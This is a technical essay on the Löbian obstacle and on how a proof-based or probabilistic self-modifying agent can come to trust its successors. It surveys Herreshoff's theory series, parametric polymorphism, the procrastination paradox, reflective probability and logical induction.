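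Now suppose the agent may also rewrite its program whenever L′ proves the new program safe. A bad rewrite could remove the rule about writing, so today's agent needs to know that whatever L′ proves safe really is safe. It can't prove this in L′, and Demski's objection applies. Requiring a proof in L for each rewrite doesn't help, because L can't prove that a program acting on proofs in L is safe.

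The fixed program also has a drawback. The agent can prove in L′ that L is consistent, but its later selves may not write a pair if their only argument for it depends on that fact.

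## Can a proof-based agent be redesigned so that its trust never runs out?

An agent that reasons in PA(7) can approve seven successors, each with a weaker theory than the one before, and then the chain stops. To continue the chain indefinitely, the register agent needs either one theory that it can pass on unchanged or an endless series of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, ..., each of which proves the next is sound. With the series, the agent would reason in Tₙ on day n and approve a later self that reasons in Tₙ₊₁.

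### Two repairs that fail

Such a series is easy to write down. For every n, let Tₙ be PA plus the soundness schema of Tₙ₊₁. Unfortunately, all these theories are inconsistent, which we can show with Löb's theorem. Let φ be the sentence "every theory in the series is inconsistent", and reason in PA as follows:

1. Suppose that PA proves φ.
2. Each Tₙ contains PA, so it proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent.
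3. Each Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, because it has the soundness schema of Tₙ₊₁ among its axioms.
4. So each Tₙ is inconsistent, and φ is true.

PA now proves Prov(φ) → φ, so by Löb's theorem it also proves φ. Since PA is sound, φ is true. An agent that used this series could prove that 5 and 5 are right on its first morning.

The designers could instead keep the theory unchanged and loosen the rule for when the agent may act. Weaver's looser rule lets the agent act on a proof that A is provable, just as it would on a proof of A. Perhaps the agent should also accept a proof that it is provable that A is provable, and so on to any depth.

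One way to state this rule is to call an action *acceptable* if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable, and to let the agent do anything that T proves acceptable. By the second half of this definition, writing 5 and 5 is acceptable if T proves that it is. T can prove that conditional, so by Löb's theorem it proves that writing 5 and 5 is acceptable. The same argument works for every action, so the agent may do anything.

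In a more careful version that counts the layers, the agent may act once it has proved "for some number k, there is a proof k layers deep that this action is safe". If T is sound, this agent never writes a wrong pair. But it can't approve a later self that follows the same rule. When the later self acts, it has proved that such a k exists, and the agent must conclude from this that such a k really does exist. That step is another instance of the soundness schema that T can't prove.

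### Trust with a condition attached

Marcello Herreshoff found a repair for the endless series, and he and Yudkowsky published the repair in 2013. It makes each theory's trust in the next conditional on something that is true but PA can't prove in general.

The condition concerns standard set theory, which is strong enough for almost all of mathematics and much stronger than PA. Let ψ(n) be the claim that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in set theory. Tₙ now consists of PA and every statement of the form

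ψ(n) → (if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ).

If set theory is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, then no number codes such a proof. PA can prove this for any particular number by decoding it. So T₇ proves ψ(7), and therefore proves the soundness schema of T₈ without the condition. The same is true on every other day, so the agent can always approve tomorrow's self.

The argument against the original series now fails at line 3, because it needs PA to prove that *every* Tₙ proves the next theory consistent. PA can prove ψ(n) for each number separately, but it can't prove that ψ(n) holds for all numbers, because that would amount to proving that set theory is consistent.

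We still need a reason to think that the new theories are consistent. One proof uses CT, the theory that adds a truth predicate to PA:

1. Suppose T₀ is inconsistent. Then it proves a false sentence.
2. A proof of a false sentence must use a false axiom. PA's axioms are true, so the false one must be among the axioms that T₀ adds.
3. An axiom of the form "ψ(0) → (if T₁ proves φ, then φ)" is false only if ψ(0) is true, T₁ proves φ, and φ is false.
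4. So T₁ also proves a false sentence. By the same reasoning, ψ(1) is true and T₂ proves a false sentence, and so on.
5. By induction, ψ(n) is true for every n, which means that set theory is consistent.

CT therefore proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, set theory is consistent. If T₀ were inconsistent, CT would prove that it is, since a proof of 0 = 1 can be verified by calculation, and so CT would prove that set theory is consistent. But set theory proves everything that CT proves about numbers, so it would prove its own consistency and, by Gödel's second theorem, be inconsistent. T₀ is therefore consistent if set theory is. The later theories are then consistent too, because if T₁ were inconsistent, T₀ would prove this by calculation, contradicting its own proof that T₁ is sound.

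### What the condition costs

Fallenstein points out in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that Herreshoff's theories are consistent but unsound. An agent that uses them believes set theory is inconsistent.

To see why, we can add the assumption "set theory is consistent" to every theory in the series and call the results S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on. The new series meets all the conditions at once. Each Sₙ can also prove that Sₙ₊₁ is consistent. If Sₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ₊₁ would prove that set theory is inconsistent. Since Sₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁, it could then conclude that set theory is inconsistent, which contradicts its assumption. This reasoning works in PA for all n together, so the argument against the original series applies, and every Sₙ is inconsistent. Each Tₙ therefore proves that set theory is inconsistent.

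This belief is strange because every number the agent checks will turn out not to code a contradiction in set theory, yet the agent remains convinced that some number does. It also believes that when its successors reach that number, the condition will fail and the successor at that point will be unable to trust the next one. So it expects its line of approved successors to end, although the line never does.

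In the register task the false belief is harmless, because each Tₙ is consistent and so never proves that a wrong pair is right. But suppose someone will pay the agent $20 for correctly saying whether set theory contains a contradiction, and fine it $1,000 for a wrong answer. The agent will say it does and lose $1,000.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also claimed that the series closes the gap between provable instances and general claims. If T₀ proves "for every n, T₁ proves A(n)", it can also prove "for every n, A(n)". Weaver later showed that no consistent theory of this kind can always make the same inference about *its own* proofs. The two results are compatible because T₀ makes the inference about T₁'s proofs.

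In Weaver's counterexample, A(n) is "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T₀". T₀ can prove that T₀ proves every instance, partly because an inconsistent theory proves everything. It can't prove that T₁ proves every instance, because it can't rule out that T₁ is consistent while T₀ is inconsistent. The 2013 claim is therefore correct about an agent whose successors each use the next theory in the series, but it doesn't apply to an agent that wants to keep its current theory.

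### An unspecified number of steps

Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism, which the 2013 paper also describes, does let the agent keep its theory. The name comes from programming, where it refers to code that works for many types of data without being told which. Fallenstein adds to PA a new symbol, κ, which stands for some whole number without specifying which. The resulting theory, T(κ), has an axiom of this form for every statement φ:

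If κ > 0 and T(κ) proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

For example, suppose T(κ) proves that a bridge will stand for κ days. Someone who reasons in T(κ) can then conclude that if κ is positive, the bridge will stand for κ − 1 days. They can trust the theory's proofs, but each time they do, the guaranteed time falls by one day.

To check that the axioms are safe, we can show by induction that they are true whatever κ is:

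- If κ is 0, the axioms are all true, because each applies only when κ > 0.
- Suppose that the axioms are true when κ is n. Then everything that T(κ) proves is also true when κ is n. Now let κ be n + 1. If T(κ) proves φ(κ), we know that φ(n) is true, and n is κ − 1. So the axioms are true when κ is n + 1 as well.

Every theorem of T(κ) is therefore true for every value of κ, and a theorem that doesn't mention κ is simply true. This is a clear improvement on Herreshoff's series. The axiom doesn't conflict with Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If φ is 0 = 1, the axiom implies only that T(κ) is consistent if κ is positive, and T(κ) can't prove that κ is positive, because κ might be 0.

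In the register task, let the agent take an action only if it has proved in T(κ) that nobody will write a wrong pair in the κ days starting today. It switches itself off if it has no such proof for any other action. Suppose today it wants to stay on and write nothing.

- If κ is 0, there are no days to worry about.
- If κ is positive, tomorrow's self will act only with a proof in T(κ) that the κ days starting tomorrow are safe. By the axiom, the κ − 1 days starting tomorrow are safe. Today is safe too, which makes κ days in all.

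The agent has proved what it needed, so it keeps itself running. Trust used up one step, but one day will also have passed, so the two cancel out. Its later self can repeat the argument tomorrow in the same theory and by the same standard. Since the theorem is true for every value of κ, the designers can go further and conclude that nobody will write a wrong pair within any given number of days, and therefore that nobody ever will.

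The obvious objection is that κ means nothing to the agent, because the agent's goal is about money and registers, and κ doesn't count anything in the world. Similarly, if a doctor told you that a drug was safe for κ days but couldn't say whether κ was a million or zero, you would be right to ask for more information.

The designers can answer that κ may be any number, but the agent can't use this answer. Suppose T(κ) included a rule for replacing κ with 1 in any theorem. The rule would turn "if κ > 0, then T(κ) is consistent" into a proof that T(κ) is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem T(κ) would be inconsistent. So the agent acts safely on a criterion that differs slightly from its goal, and only the designers can see why meeting the criterion is good enough. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff didn't propose either of their repairs as a realistic set of beliefs.

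### The procrastination paradox

So far the agent has only had to avoid writing a wrong pair. A different problem arises when it has to get something done. Suppose an agent must press a button at least once, on any day. Each day it searches for a proof that a later self will press it. If it finds one, it does nothing that day. Otherwise it presses the button.

An agent that uses Herreshoff's series can reason on day 0 as follows:

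1. Tomorrow's self will either press the button or find a proof in T₁ that a later self will press it.
2. Whatever T₁ proves is true.
3. Either way, a later self will press the button.

So it does nothing today. Tomorrow it reasons the same way, with T₂ in place of T₁, and so on every day after that. The agent never presses the button, although each day it has a proof that it will.

These proofs have a false conclusion, so the theories can't be sound. Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* describes a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If each theory in an infinite series contains PA and proves that the next is sound, then the theories are true only of structures that contain nonstandard numbers. "A later self presses the button" can be true in such a structure because the button is pressed on a nonstandard day, which comes after day 1, day 2 and every other ordinary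 day. The theorem covers every series of this kind, so replacing ψ with some other condition can't help.

The paradox also explains the agent's false belief about set theory. The agent believes that the condition will eventually fail, and that its later self will then be unable to trust the next one and will have to press the button. If the agent were right, its procrastination would be harmless.

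Parametric polymorphism avoids the paradox. An agent that uses T(κ) can prove only that a later self will press the button if κ is positive. It needs an unconditional proof to justify waiting, so it can't put off pressing the button this way. Suppose the standard were relaxed so that a proof of the conditional claim was enough. Tomorrow's self would then wait on such a proof, and trusting that proof lowers κ by one. Today's agent could therefore prove only that a later self will press the button if κ is greater than 1, which doesn't meet even the relaxed standard. In any case, everything T(κ) proves is true, so an agent that relies on it can't wait forever while proving each day that it will act later.

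Consistent theories were enough to avoid wrong pairs, because a calculation refutes any false claim that a pair is right. The claim that somebody will press the button one day can't be refuted this way, because however long we wait, it might still happen later. A consistent theory can therefore prove this claim when it is false, and only soundness rules that out.

Fallenstein and Soares present the procrastination paradox and the Löbian obstacle as opposite failures. In the first, a naive agent puts off an important task forever; in the second, it can't justify even obviously safe changes to itself. The first seems more worrying for an agent that wants to survive in order to finish something. Every day it has a proof that its later self will finish the task, which gives it a reason to stay alive but no reason to start work.

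A deadline would solve this particular problem. If the agent must press the button by day 100, it may wait until then, but on day 100 it can no longer rely on a later version of itself to press it.

### Trusting only consistency

A sound series is possible if each theory proves less about the next. Fallenstein and Paul Christiano found one at a workshop in December 2013. Their Tₙ adds just one axiom to PA:

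ψ(n) → Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

Here ψ(n) is the same condition as in Herreshoff's series, and PA can prove it for each n. So each Tₙ proves that the next theory is consistent but doesn't have that theory's soundness schema.

Fallenstein proves that T₀ is consistent by reasoning inside set theory. Suppose that set theory is inconsistent. Then some smallest number, say 3, codes a contradiction in it. The condition fails for T₃, which therefore proves nothing beyond PA. T₂ then amounts to PA plus "PA is consistent", T₁ to PA plus "T₂ is consistent", and T₀ to PA plus "T₁ is consistent". Set theory can prove that any finite tower of this kind is consistent, so it can prove that if T₀ is inconsistent, set theory is consistent. As with Herreshoff's series, Gödel's second theorem then implies that T₀ is consistent if set theory is.

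The same goes for all the later theories, and this makes them sound too, since each adds to PA only a true claim about the next one's consistency. Fallenstein also mentions a variant in which ψ(n) concerns contradictions in T₀ itself. This variant requires only that the finite towers are consistent, so it needs no assumption about set theory.

Consistency is enough to ensure that when a theory containing PA proves that all numbers have some mechanically checkable property, the claim is true. If it were false, a calculation could confirm a counterexample, so a consistent theory couldn't prove it. "Nobody will ever write a wrong pair" is a claim of this form, so the register agent can approve tomorrow's self, which can approve the next one, and so on indefinitely. All their beliefs are true, and none of them needs a symbol like κ. Fallenstein gives "do not destroy the world" as an example of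 a suitable goal, provided that a limited amount of calculation would settle whether the world still exists at a given time.

The agent presses the button itself. It can't use the series to put this off, because "a later self will press it" isn't a claim of the right form.

The theories get weaker, since T₀ proves that T₁ is consistent and T₁ can't prove its own consistency. But logicians measure the strength of theories by ordinals, which can't decrease forever, so from some point on all the theories have the same ordinal. Fallenstein conjectures that they all have PA's ordinal. The loss of strength is much smaller than in the chain from PA(7) to PA(0).

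The problem has a solution for the register task. The agent's goal must be one that a single bad event would ruin, and its designers must choose its theories carefully. They must also believe that the finite towers are consistent, or that set theory is.

### Theories that prove their own consistency

Gödel's second theorem applies only to theories with enough arithmetic, so one could also try giving the agent a theory with less. Beginning in the 1990s, the logician Dan Willard constructed theories that prove their own consistency. They don't assume that every pair of numbers has a product, and some don't even assume that every pair has a sum. Instead they use operations such as subtraction and division, which never produce a larger number than the one they start from. In such a theory, 2 + 6 = 8 becomes 8 − 6 = 2, and 2 × 6 = 12 becomes the statement that 12 is the smallest number that gives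 2 when divided by 6, ignoring remainders.

Willard's theories prove their own consistency by taking it as an axiom. A theory that contains PA and an axiom asserting its own consistency is inconsistent. The usual argument for this needs the internal checking condition, which says that for any proof, there is a longer proof that the first one is correct. A theory that can't show that large numbers exist can't always show that the longer proof exists. The hard part of Willard's work was to prove, from outside the theories, that the axiom doesn't make them inconsistent.

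This doesn't help the register agent much. To conclude that its later self will write no wrong pair, the agent has to show that every wrong pair has a refutation, then combine that refutation with the later self's supposed proof to get a contradiction. Both steps produce larger code numbers, and the theory may be unable to prove that these numbers exist. Even if the agent could get around this, it would gain only what the series by Fallenstein and Christiano already provides, and it would lose the ability to prove that numbers can always be multiplied.

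The logician Sergei Artemov has recently claimed that PA proves its own consistency, if we state consistency properly. The usual formula is "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1". Artemov objects that in PA this also covers nonstandard numbers, which don't code real proofs. He prefers to treat consistency as an infinite list of claims, one for each real proof, that the proof doesn't end in 0 = 1. He counts the whole list as proved if we can give a procedure that turns each real proof into a PA proof of the corresponding claim, and show in PA that the procedure always works. PA can do this because any one proof contains only finitely many sentences, and PA can define truth for sentences up to any fixed complexity.

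Whether this counts as proving consistency depends partly on what "consistency" should mean, but the agent's problem is the same either way. Artemov's proof shows that for every proof, *PA proves* that it doesn't end in 0 = 1, and the agent needs the same statement without "PA proves". It faced this gap with Goodstein sequences too. The result also shouldn't reassure an agent that doubts its theory, because by Feferman's argument, PA can prove the corresponding statement for any theory that contains PA and has a mechanical list of axioms, including inconsistent ones.

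### Christiano's doubt

In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Christiano asks why an agent that can't trust its own reasoning should "even believe that its own continued existence is valuable." That question underlies all these repairs, but he doubts that answering it requires a special theory of self-modification.

Suppose an agent can estimate any quantity as well as people can, and is considering an outcome in which another agent exists, which may be a successor or its own later self. How much the other agent's existence would serve the first agent's goal is one more quantity to estimate. If the first agent estimates well, its estimate won't be predictably too high or too low, so it will give the other agent's existence the right weight.

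An agent that rewrites itself repeatedly might need much more confidence than this, since even a one-in-a-million risk per change is too high for a billion changes. Christiano replies that the agent might need only tens of changes. Ten improvements of 30% each compound to a more than 13-fold gain, and by then the agent is so much better at design that its earlier methods are obsolete. Each version can also watch the next one at work before relying on it.

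Designers might also leave out a valid way of reasoning, which the agent and all its successors would then reject forever. Christiano expects a good reasoner to adopt whatever ways of reasoning lead to correct predictions. He points out that people have no axiom of self-trust and trust themselves only as far as their record supports. In his view, an agent should treat its own judgement like that of a wise colleague, as strong evidence that other evidence can outweigh. For example, if it finds that it assigns a 49% probability to "I assign this sentence a probability below 50%", it should change its mind and believe the sentence.

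Christiano seems right that an agent with good estimates has no special difficulty valuing its own survival. But this assumes the agent already judges its later self well, and he grants that it is unclear how an agent learns that a source is trustworthy. For a proof-based agent, following his advice would mean no longer requiring proof.

*Trustworthy automated philosophy?*, Fallenstein's reply, accepts much of this. If people had an agent that shared their goals, reasoned as well as they do and had a design they understood, it could plausibly improve itself ten or twenty times under supervision. But Fallenstein doubts whether anyone could know they had such an agent. They would need to be confident that it was really pursuing the goal they gave it, and that its reasoning would remain sound on surprising problems that nobody had tested.

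Formal proofs can provide that confidence in many areas. In Fallenstein's example, an agent that needs a new database program can use ordinary uncertain judgement to choose the algorithms, then prove that the finished code meets its specification. The agent would also use something close to proof wherever a mistake would be catastrophic, including when changing its own decision-making.

Tests are a poor substitute here. Yudkowsky suggested in discussion that an agent that had proved fifty interesting theorems to the satisfaction of top mathematicians would probably reason well in general. Fallenstein objected that proving theorems doesn't test how an agent will react if it finds that its goal is stated in concepts that don't fit the world. People cope fairly well with strange new situations, but natural selection may have made them unusually robust. And nobody can run a hundred agents through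 a long series of self-improvements and count how many turn out well.

Fallenstein concedes that some self-modification needs no new logic. Milawa, a program that checks proofs, lets a user replace its checker with a more powerful one, given a proof that the new checker accepts only theorems the old one could also have proved. Milawa avoids the Löbian obstacle because the part that replaces the checker never changes, so nobody has to prove anything about how a later checker would approve its own replacement. This works for a proof checker, but Fallenstein thinks an unchanging part would be a problem for an agent acting in the world, which shouldn't be tied to one design forever.

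Christiano also argues that if the problem turns out to be hard, people can leave it to machines that reason as well as they do. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, reply to this general idea that it is risky to delegate a crucial task before understanding exactly what the task is. For instance, it would have been hard to ask a machine for good ways to revise one's confidence in a claim before anyone understood probability theory. But they accept that early machines could do some of the work if people had good enough reason to trust the results.

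## Does reasoning in probabilities remove the problem?

An agent that reasons in probabilities doesn't have to choose between accepting an instance of the soundness schema and doing without it. It can be 99% confident that its conclusions are true, which sounds like a more sensible kind of self-trust anyway. But it may also have to assign probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities, and some of these are as awkward as the liar. Suppose someone hands it this sentence, D:

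"You assign me a probability below 30%."

If the agent assigns D a probability of 20%, and knows that it does, it knows that D is true and should assign it 100%. If it assigns 40%, D is false and should get 0%. At exactly 30%, D is also false, because 30% isn't below 30%. So an agent that always knows its own probabilities exactly can't give D any probability.

In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that D can have a probability of exactly 30% if the agent knows its own probabilities to within any margin of error, however small, but not exactly.

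### Almost exact self-knowledge

Their construction starts from a theory such as PA and adds a symbol for the agent's own probabilities. Let P(φ) be the probability the agent really assigns to φ, and let P("φ"), with quotation marks, be the agent's way of referring to that number in its own language. The probabilities have to meet two conditions:

- *Coherence*: theorems get probability 1, contradictions get 0, and P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ).
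- *Reflection*: for all fractions a and b, if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P("φ") < b) = 1.

For example, if the agent is 70% confident of rain, it is certain that its confidence is between 69% and 71%, between 69.99% and 70.01%, and so on.

These conditions require the probability of D to be 30%. If P(D) were below 30%, the agent would be certain of that and therefore certain of D, so P(D) would be 100%. If P(D) were above 30%, the agent would be certain that D was false, so P(D) would be 0%.

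The agent is now certain that its probability for D is within a millionth of 30%, within a billionth, and so on for every ordinary fraction. It still gives a 30% chance to the value being below 30% and a 70% chance to its being 30% or more. If the value is below 30%, the gap must be smaller than every ordinary fraction. No such gap exists, but the agent's theory can't rule it out, just as PA can't rule out nonstandard numbers.

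The rule's inequalities must be strict. A reader of *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* corrected a version that began "if a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b". With a set to 30%, that version would make the agent certain that its probability for D was above 30%, so D would get 0% after all.

To prove that suitable probabilities exist, the four authors used a fixed-point argument. Take any coherent assignment of probabilities, Q, which may be badly wrong about itself. Let F(Q) be the set of coherent assignments that describe Q correctly, meaning that they are certain of every true statement of the form "a < Q(φ) < b", written with the agent's own symbol. The aim is to find a Q that belongs to F(Q), since it would describe itself correctly. Three facts about F make this possible:

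1. F(Q) is never empty. If the symbol refers to Q, every sentence is either true or false, and giving the true ones 1 and the false ones 0 describes Q correctly.
2. If two assignments belong to F(Q), so does any average of them, because both are certain of the same statements about Q.
3. F has no sudden gaps. Suppose that a series of assignments approaches Q, and that a second series, each member of which describes its partner in the first, approaches R. If Q(φ) is strictly between a and b, the same is eventually true of the assignments approaching Q. Their partners are then certain of it, and so is R. R therefore describes Q correctly.

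A generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some Q belongs to F(Q). The argument doesn't give a way to calculate it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents the result as a loophole in Tarski's theorem about truth. Other treatments of self-referential probability give up something else. Catrin Campbell-Moore's *How to express self-referential probability* adapts Kripke's theory of truth, so that some sentences get only a range of probabilities, at worst everything from 0 to 1.

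The loophole is narrow, because the reflection condition describes the agent from outside, and we would also like the agent itself to believe something similar. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that the agent can't assign positive probability to the statement that it is coherent and that an internal version of the reflection condition holds. Similarly, PA is sound but can't prove its own soundness.

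### What happens to Löb's theorem

Stuart Armstrong asked in 2013 whether Löb's theorem still holds when high probability replaces proof. Let B(φ) mean that an agent assigns φ a probability of at least 99%. The corresponding theorem would be that an agent certain of "if B(φ), then φ" must also be certain of φ.

With the probabilities just described, this is false. Let φ be the claim that 5 and 5 are right, which a calculation refutes, so that P(φ) = 0. By reflection, the agent is certain that its probability for φ is below 1%. It is therefore certain that B(φ) is false, which makes it certain of the conditional "if I am at least 99% confident that 5 and 5 are right, then they are right", even though it doesn't believe that they are right. A consistent proof-based agent could never prove the matching statement, "if I can prove that 5 and 5 are right, then they are right".

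Löb's proof fails for probabilities at two steps. It needs the agent to be confident of ψ whenever it is confident of φ and of φ → ψ, but two premises at 99% guarantee only 98% for the conclusion. It also needs the agent to be able to confirm its own confidence, but an agent whose probability for φ is exactly 99% can be certain only that this probability is above, say, 98.999%. According to a comment on Armstrong's post *Probabilistic Löb theorem*, no other proof could succeed, because any probabilities with the properties that Christiano and his co-authors established are a counterexample to the probabilistic version of the theorem.

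*Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* concludes that there is no Löbian obstacle to probabilistic self-trust. This is right, but it only removes an argument that such trust is impossible. The agent can accept the conditional about 5 and 5 because it already knows that it doesn't believe them to be right. To decide whether to stay on, it must judge a pair it hasn't seen, chosen by a later self whose probabilities will have changed. Neither condition covers that case, and knowing its own probabilities doesn't make them accurate. When Yudkowsky announced the result in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, he warned that it didn't resolve the obstacle. Resolving it would take a computable version and a worked example of a self-modifying agent using it.

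Losing Löb's theorem also has a price. The agents that could quit, continue or explode needed the theorem to prove that they would all continue. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* suggests a replacement. Let x be "every agent continues", and suppose the agents' design ensures that they will all continue if they are confident of the conditional "if B(x), then x". Then:

1. If x is true, the conditional is true as well, so agents that are confident of x are confident of the conditional.
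2. By their design, agents that are confident of the conditional all continue. So if B(x), then x.
3. This proves the conditional. The agents are confident of anything proved, so they are confident of the conditional, and they all continue.

This argument requires the agents to be confident of theorems, and to be at least as confident of anything that follows from a single claim as they are of the claim itself. It never combines two uncertain premises, so confidence doesn't fall from one step to the next.

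### The button again

An agent with these probabilities can be certain of something false. One example is the sentence "You assign me a probability below 100%." If the agent did assign it a probability below 100%, it would be certain that it did, and so certain of the sentence, which is a contradiction. The agent must therefore assign it 100%, which makes the sentence false. A consistent theory also can't contain both "whatever has probability 100% is true" and the rule that its theorems have probability 100%, because Montague's paradox still works if we read "the agent knows φ" as "φ has probability 100%". The same conflict arises in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022), which uses a language whose only added symbol is for probability.

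Fallenstein showed that a similar error brings back the procrastination paradox. In this version, the agent presses the button each day unless it is at least 99% confident that a later self will press it. Let Bₙ be the claim that somebody presses the button on day n or later.

1. Suppose that P(Bₙ) is below 99%.
2. Pressing after day n is one way for Bₙ to be true, so P(Bₙ₊₁) is also below 99%.
3. By reflection, the agent is certain of this, so it is certain that the button gets pressed on day n.
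4. P(Bₙ) is then 100%, which contradicts line 1.

So P(Bₙ) is at least 99% for every n. Each day the agent is confident enough to wait, and nobody ever presses the button. The same argument works for any other threshold, even if the agent waits only when it is *certain* that a later self will press, so the problem isn't carelessness about small risks.

The paradox also affects reflective oracles, which are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* shows that an oracle can consistently assign probability 1 to the button eventually being pressed even though no agent ever presses it. The definition of a reflective oracle allows the agents to procrastinate in this way but doesn't require it.

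### Beliefs as prices

The fixed-point argument produces one finished set of probabilities, which no program can compute in general. A real agent changes its mind as it thinks. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them every day.

They treat each probability as a price. If the program gives "2 and 6 are right" a probability of 90% on some day, anyone can buy or sell a 90-cent share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. A slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences over time. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling in response to the prices. It is efficient if computing its strategy for day n takes an amount of time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

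A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. We value the holdings under every assignment of truth and falsehood that fits the proofs found so far. A *logical inductor* is a market that no efficient trader exploits. This weakens the requirement that nobody can make a Dutch book against an agent. The full requirement would be unreasonable here, since anyone who knew one more theorem than the agent could take its money.

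The program finds its prices by combining all the efficient traders into one, with a limit on what each can lose, and choosing prices at which the combined trader has almost nothing to gain. Suppose a trader buys shares in D when the price is below 30 cents and sells when it is above, trading less as the price nears 30 cents. At 30 cents it does nothing, so the price can stay there. If the trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling, there might be no stable price. *Logical Induction* therefore requires strategies to respond continuously to prices. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that there are prices at which no trade is profitable. The program searches for prices close enough to these to limit the combined trader's gain to 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n and less than $1 in total.

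Any pattern that an efficient trader could profit from must eventually show up in the prices. If a simple program lists an endless series of theorems whose proofs are very long, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, perhaps centuries before the prover proves that theorem. If no efficient method can predict the distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. The price of any single sentence settles toward a fixed value, because otherwise a trader could keep buying it low and selling it high.

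Such an agent also comes to trust PA in a limited way. On day n it is nearly certain that no proof of 0 = 1 has fewer than f(n) symbols, where f can be any computable function, however fast it grows. This is all the register agent needs if its later self will consider only proofs up to such a length. The agent also learns to distrust inconsistent theories, even when the shortest contradiction is too long to find in time, so it isn't simply assuming that theories are consistent. If proofs can be of any length, it never becomes certain whether PA is consistent.

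It also handles sentences like D. Let Dₙ be "the price of this sentence on day n is below 30 cents". As n increases, the price of Dₙ on day n approaches 30 cents. It gets so close that no efficient trader can predict which side of 30 cents it will fall on, and it looks 30% likely to be below.

### The self-trust theorem

The probability a logical inductor gives a claim today roughly equals the probability it expects to give it later. This resembles van Fraassen's reflection principle, but an agent can meet this condition without trusting its later opinions. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper by the same five authors, describes someone who thinks a claim is 50% likely and expects to learn the truth later but then believe the opposite. Their expected later probability is 50%, the same as today's, even though they are certain their later opinion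 will be wrong.

The self-trust theorem rules this out, in the long run. Let m be a later day, fixed by a simple rule such as m = 2n, let φₙ be a sentence that a simple program produces for day n, and let pₙ be a probability. Then

Eₙ[1(φₙ) · I(Pₘ(φₙ) > pₙ)] ≳ pₙ · Eₙ[I(Pₘ(φₙ) > pₙ)]

Here Eₙ is the expectation on day n, Pₘ(φₙ) is the probability of φₙ on day m, and 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. I is 0 when the later probability is pₙ or less, rises steadily to 1 over a short interval above pₙ, and stays at 1 beyond that. The sign ≳ means that any amount by which the left side falls below the right shrinks to zero as n grows.

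The agent considers φ at least about 95% likely under the supposition that it will later think φ more than 95% likely, even if it thinks φ unlikely today. Dorst and colleagues' condition of total trust has the same form.

The gradual switch is necessary because of sentences such as "my probability for this sentence on day m will be below 50%". If today's agent supposes that the later probability will be 50% or more, it should conclude that the sentence is false. It can judge the sentence better than its later self because the supposition tells it exactly which side of 50% the later probability falls on. With the gradual switch, the agent is told only that the later probability will be extremely close to 50%, so it assigns the sentence a probability of about 50%.

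For the register agent, let φₙ be the sentence "the pair that my day-m self rates highest is right". The agent doesn't have to know which pair this is, so the theorem respects the Vingean principle. Suppose the later self writes the pair only if it is more than 99% confident, with a gradual switch at the threshold, and the agent is sure that it will write. If the theorem held exactly, the agent would now be at least 99% confident in the unseen pair, and continuing would be worth at least $9.80. But the theorem allows a shortfall. If the shortfall is η, the guarantee is only

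9.80 − 1,020η

which is negative once η reaches 1%. The theorem promises that η will eventually be smaller than that, without saying when.

The definition of a logical inductor doesn't guarantee that an agent's opinions are any good on a particular day. If we replace a logical inductor's prices on its first million days with nonsense, it still counts as a logical inductor, because no trader can make unlimited profits in a finite time. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on the speed of convergence, and that their program wastes resources and doesn't choose which questions to think about. An agent that must decide about one register task today might reasonably want a stronger guarantee.

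### Would a logical inductor keep its own program?

The self-trust theorem concerns beliefs that the same program will have later. An agent that can rewrite itself also has to compare its own future choices with those of other programs. Another theorem covers this comparison for an agent that chooses 0 or 1 on every turn. The agent's utility depends only on the endless sequence of choices, and choices far enough in the future have an arbitrarily small effect on it.

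Each turn, the agent uses a logical inductor to estimate the utility of choosing 0 and then carrying on as itself, and the utility of choosing 1 and then doing the same. It takes the option with the higher estimate. The inductor's traders have access to the list of past choices, because without it they might be unable to identify which sentences describe the agent's actual situation.

Now let k be a fixed number, and let R be any rival program that can quickly compute its choices in advance. Under one assumption, the gain the agent expects from letting R make the next k choices shrinks to zero or becomes negative, so the agent eventually sees no reason to hand over to R. The theorem rescales the utilities because later choices matter less and every gain would otherwise shrink to zero.

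The assumption is that, in the long run, the agent expects that letting itself choose will be as good as taking the better of the two particular options. This has to be true even if another program made a few of the earlier choices, and the agent's estimates have to converge at a known rate.

With two turns, the agent will choose at least as well as R tomorrow, even if R chose today. An inductor's current expectations match what it expects its later expectations to be, so today it regards "R today, then me" as at least as good as "R on both days". It also chooses the better option today, so "me on both days" is at least as good as "R today, then me", and therefore as "R on both days". Repeating the argument covers any fixed number of turns.

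Extending it to a growing number of turns causes problems, because each extra turn needs one more approximation to be good enough. Imagine someone who could reach a distant island by swimming steadily but isn't quite sure they will keep swimming. If they are 99.9% confident of each of the next thousand strokes, and the doubts are independent, they have only a 37% chance of making all of them. They may sensibly stay on the beach, and an agent may prefer a rival program for the same reason.

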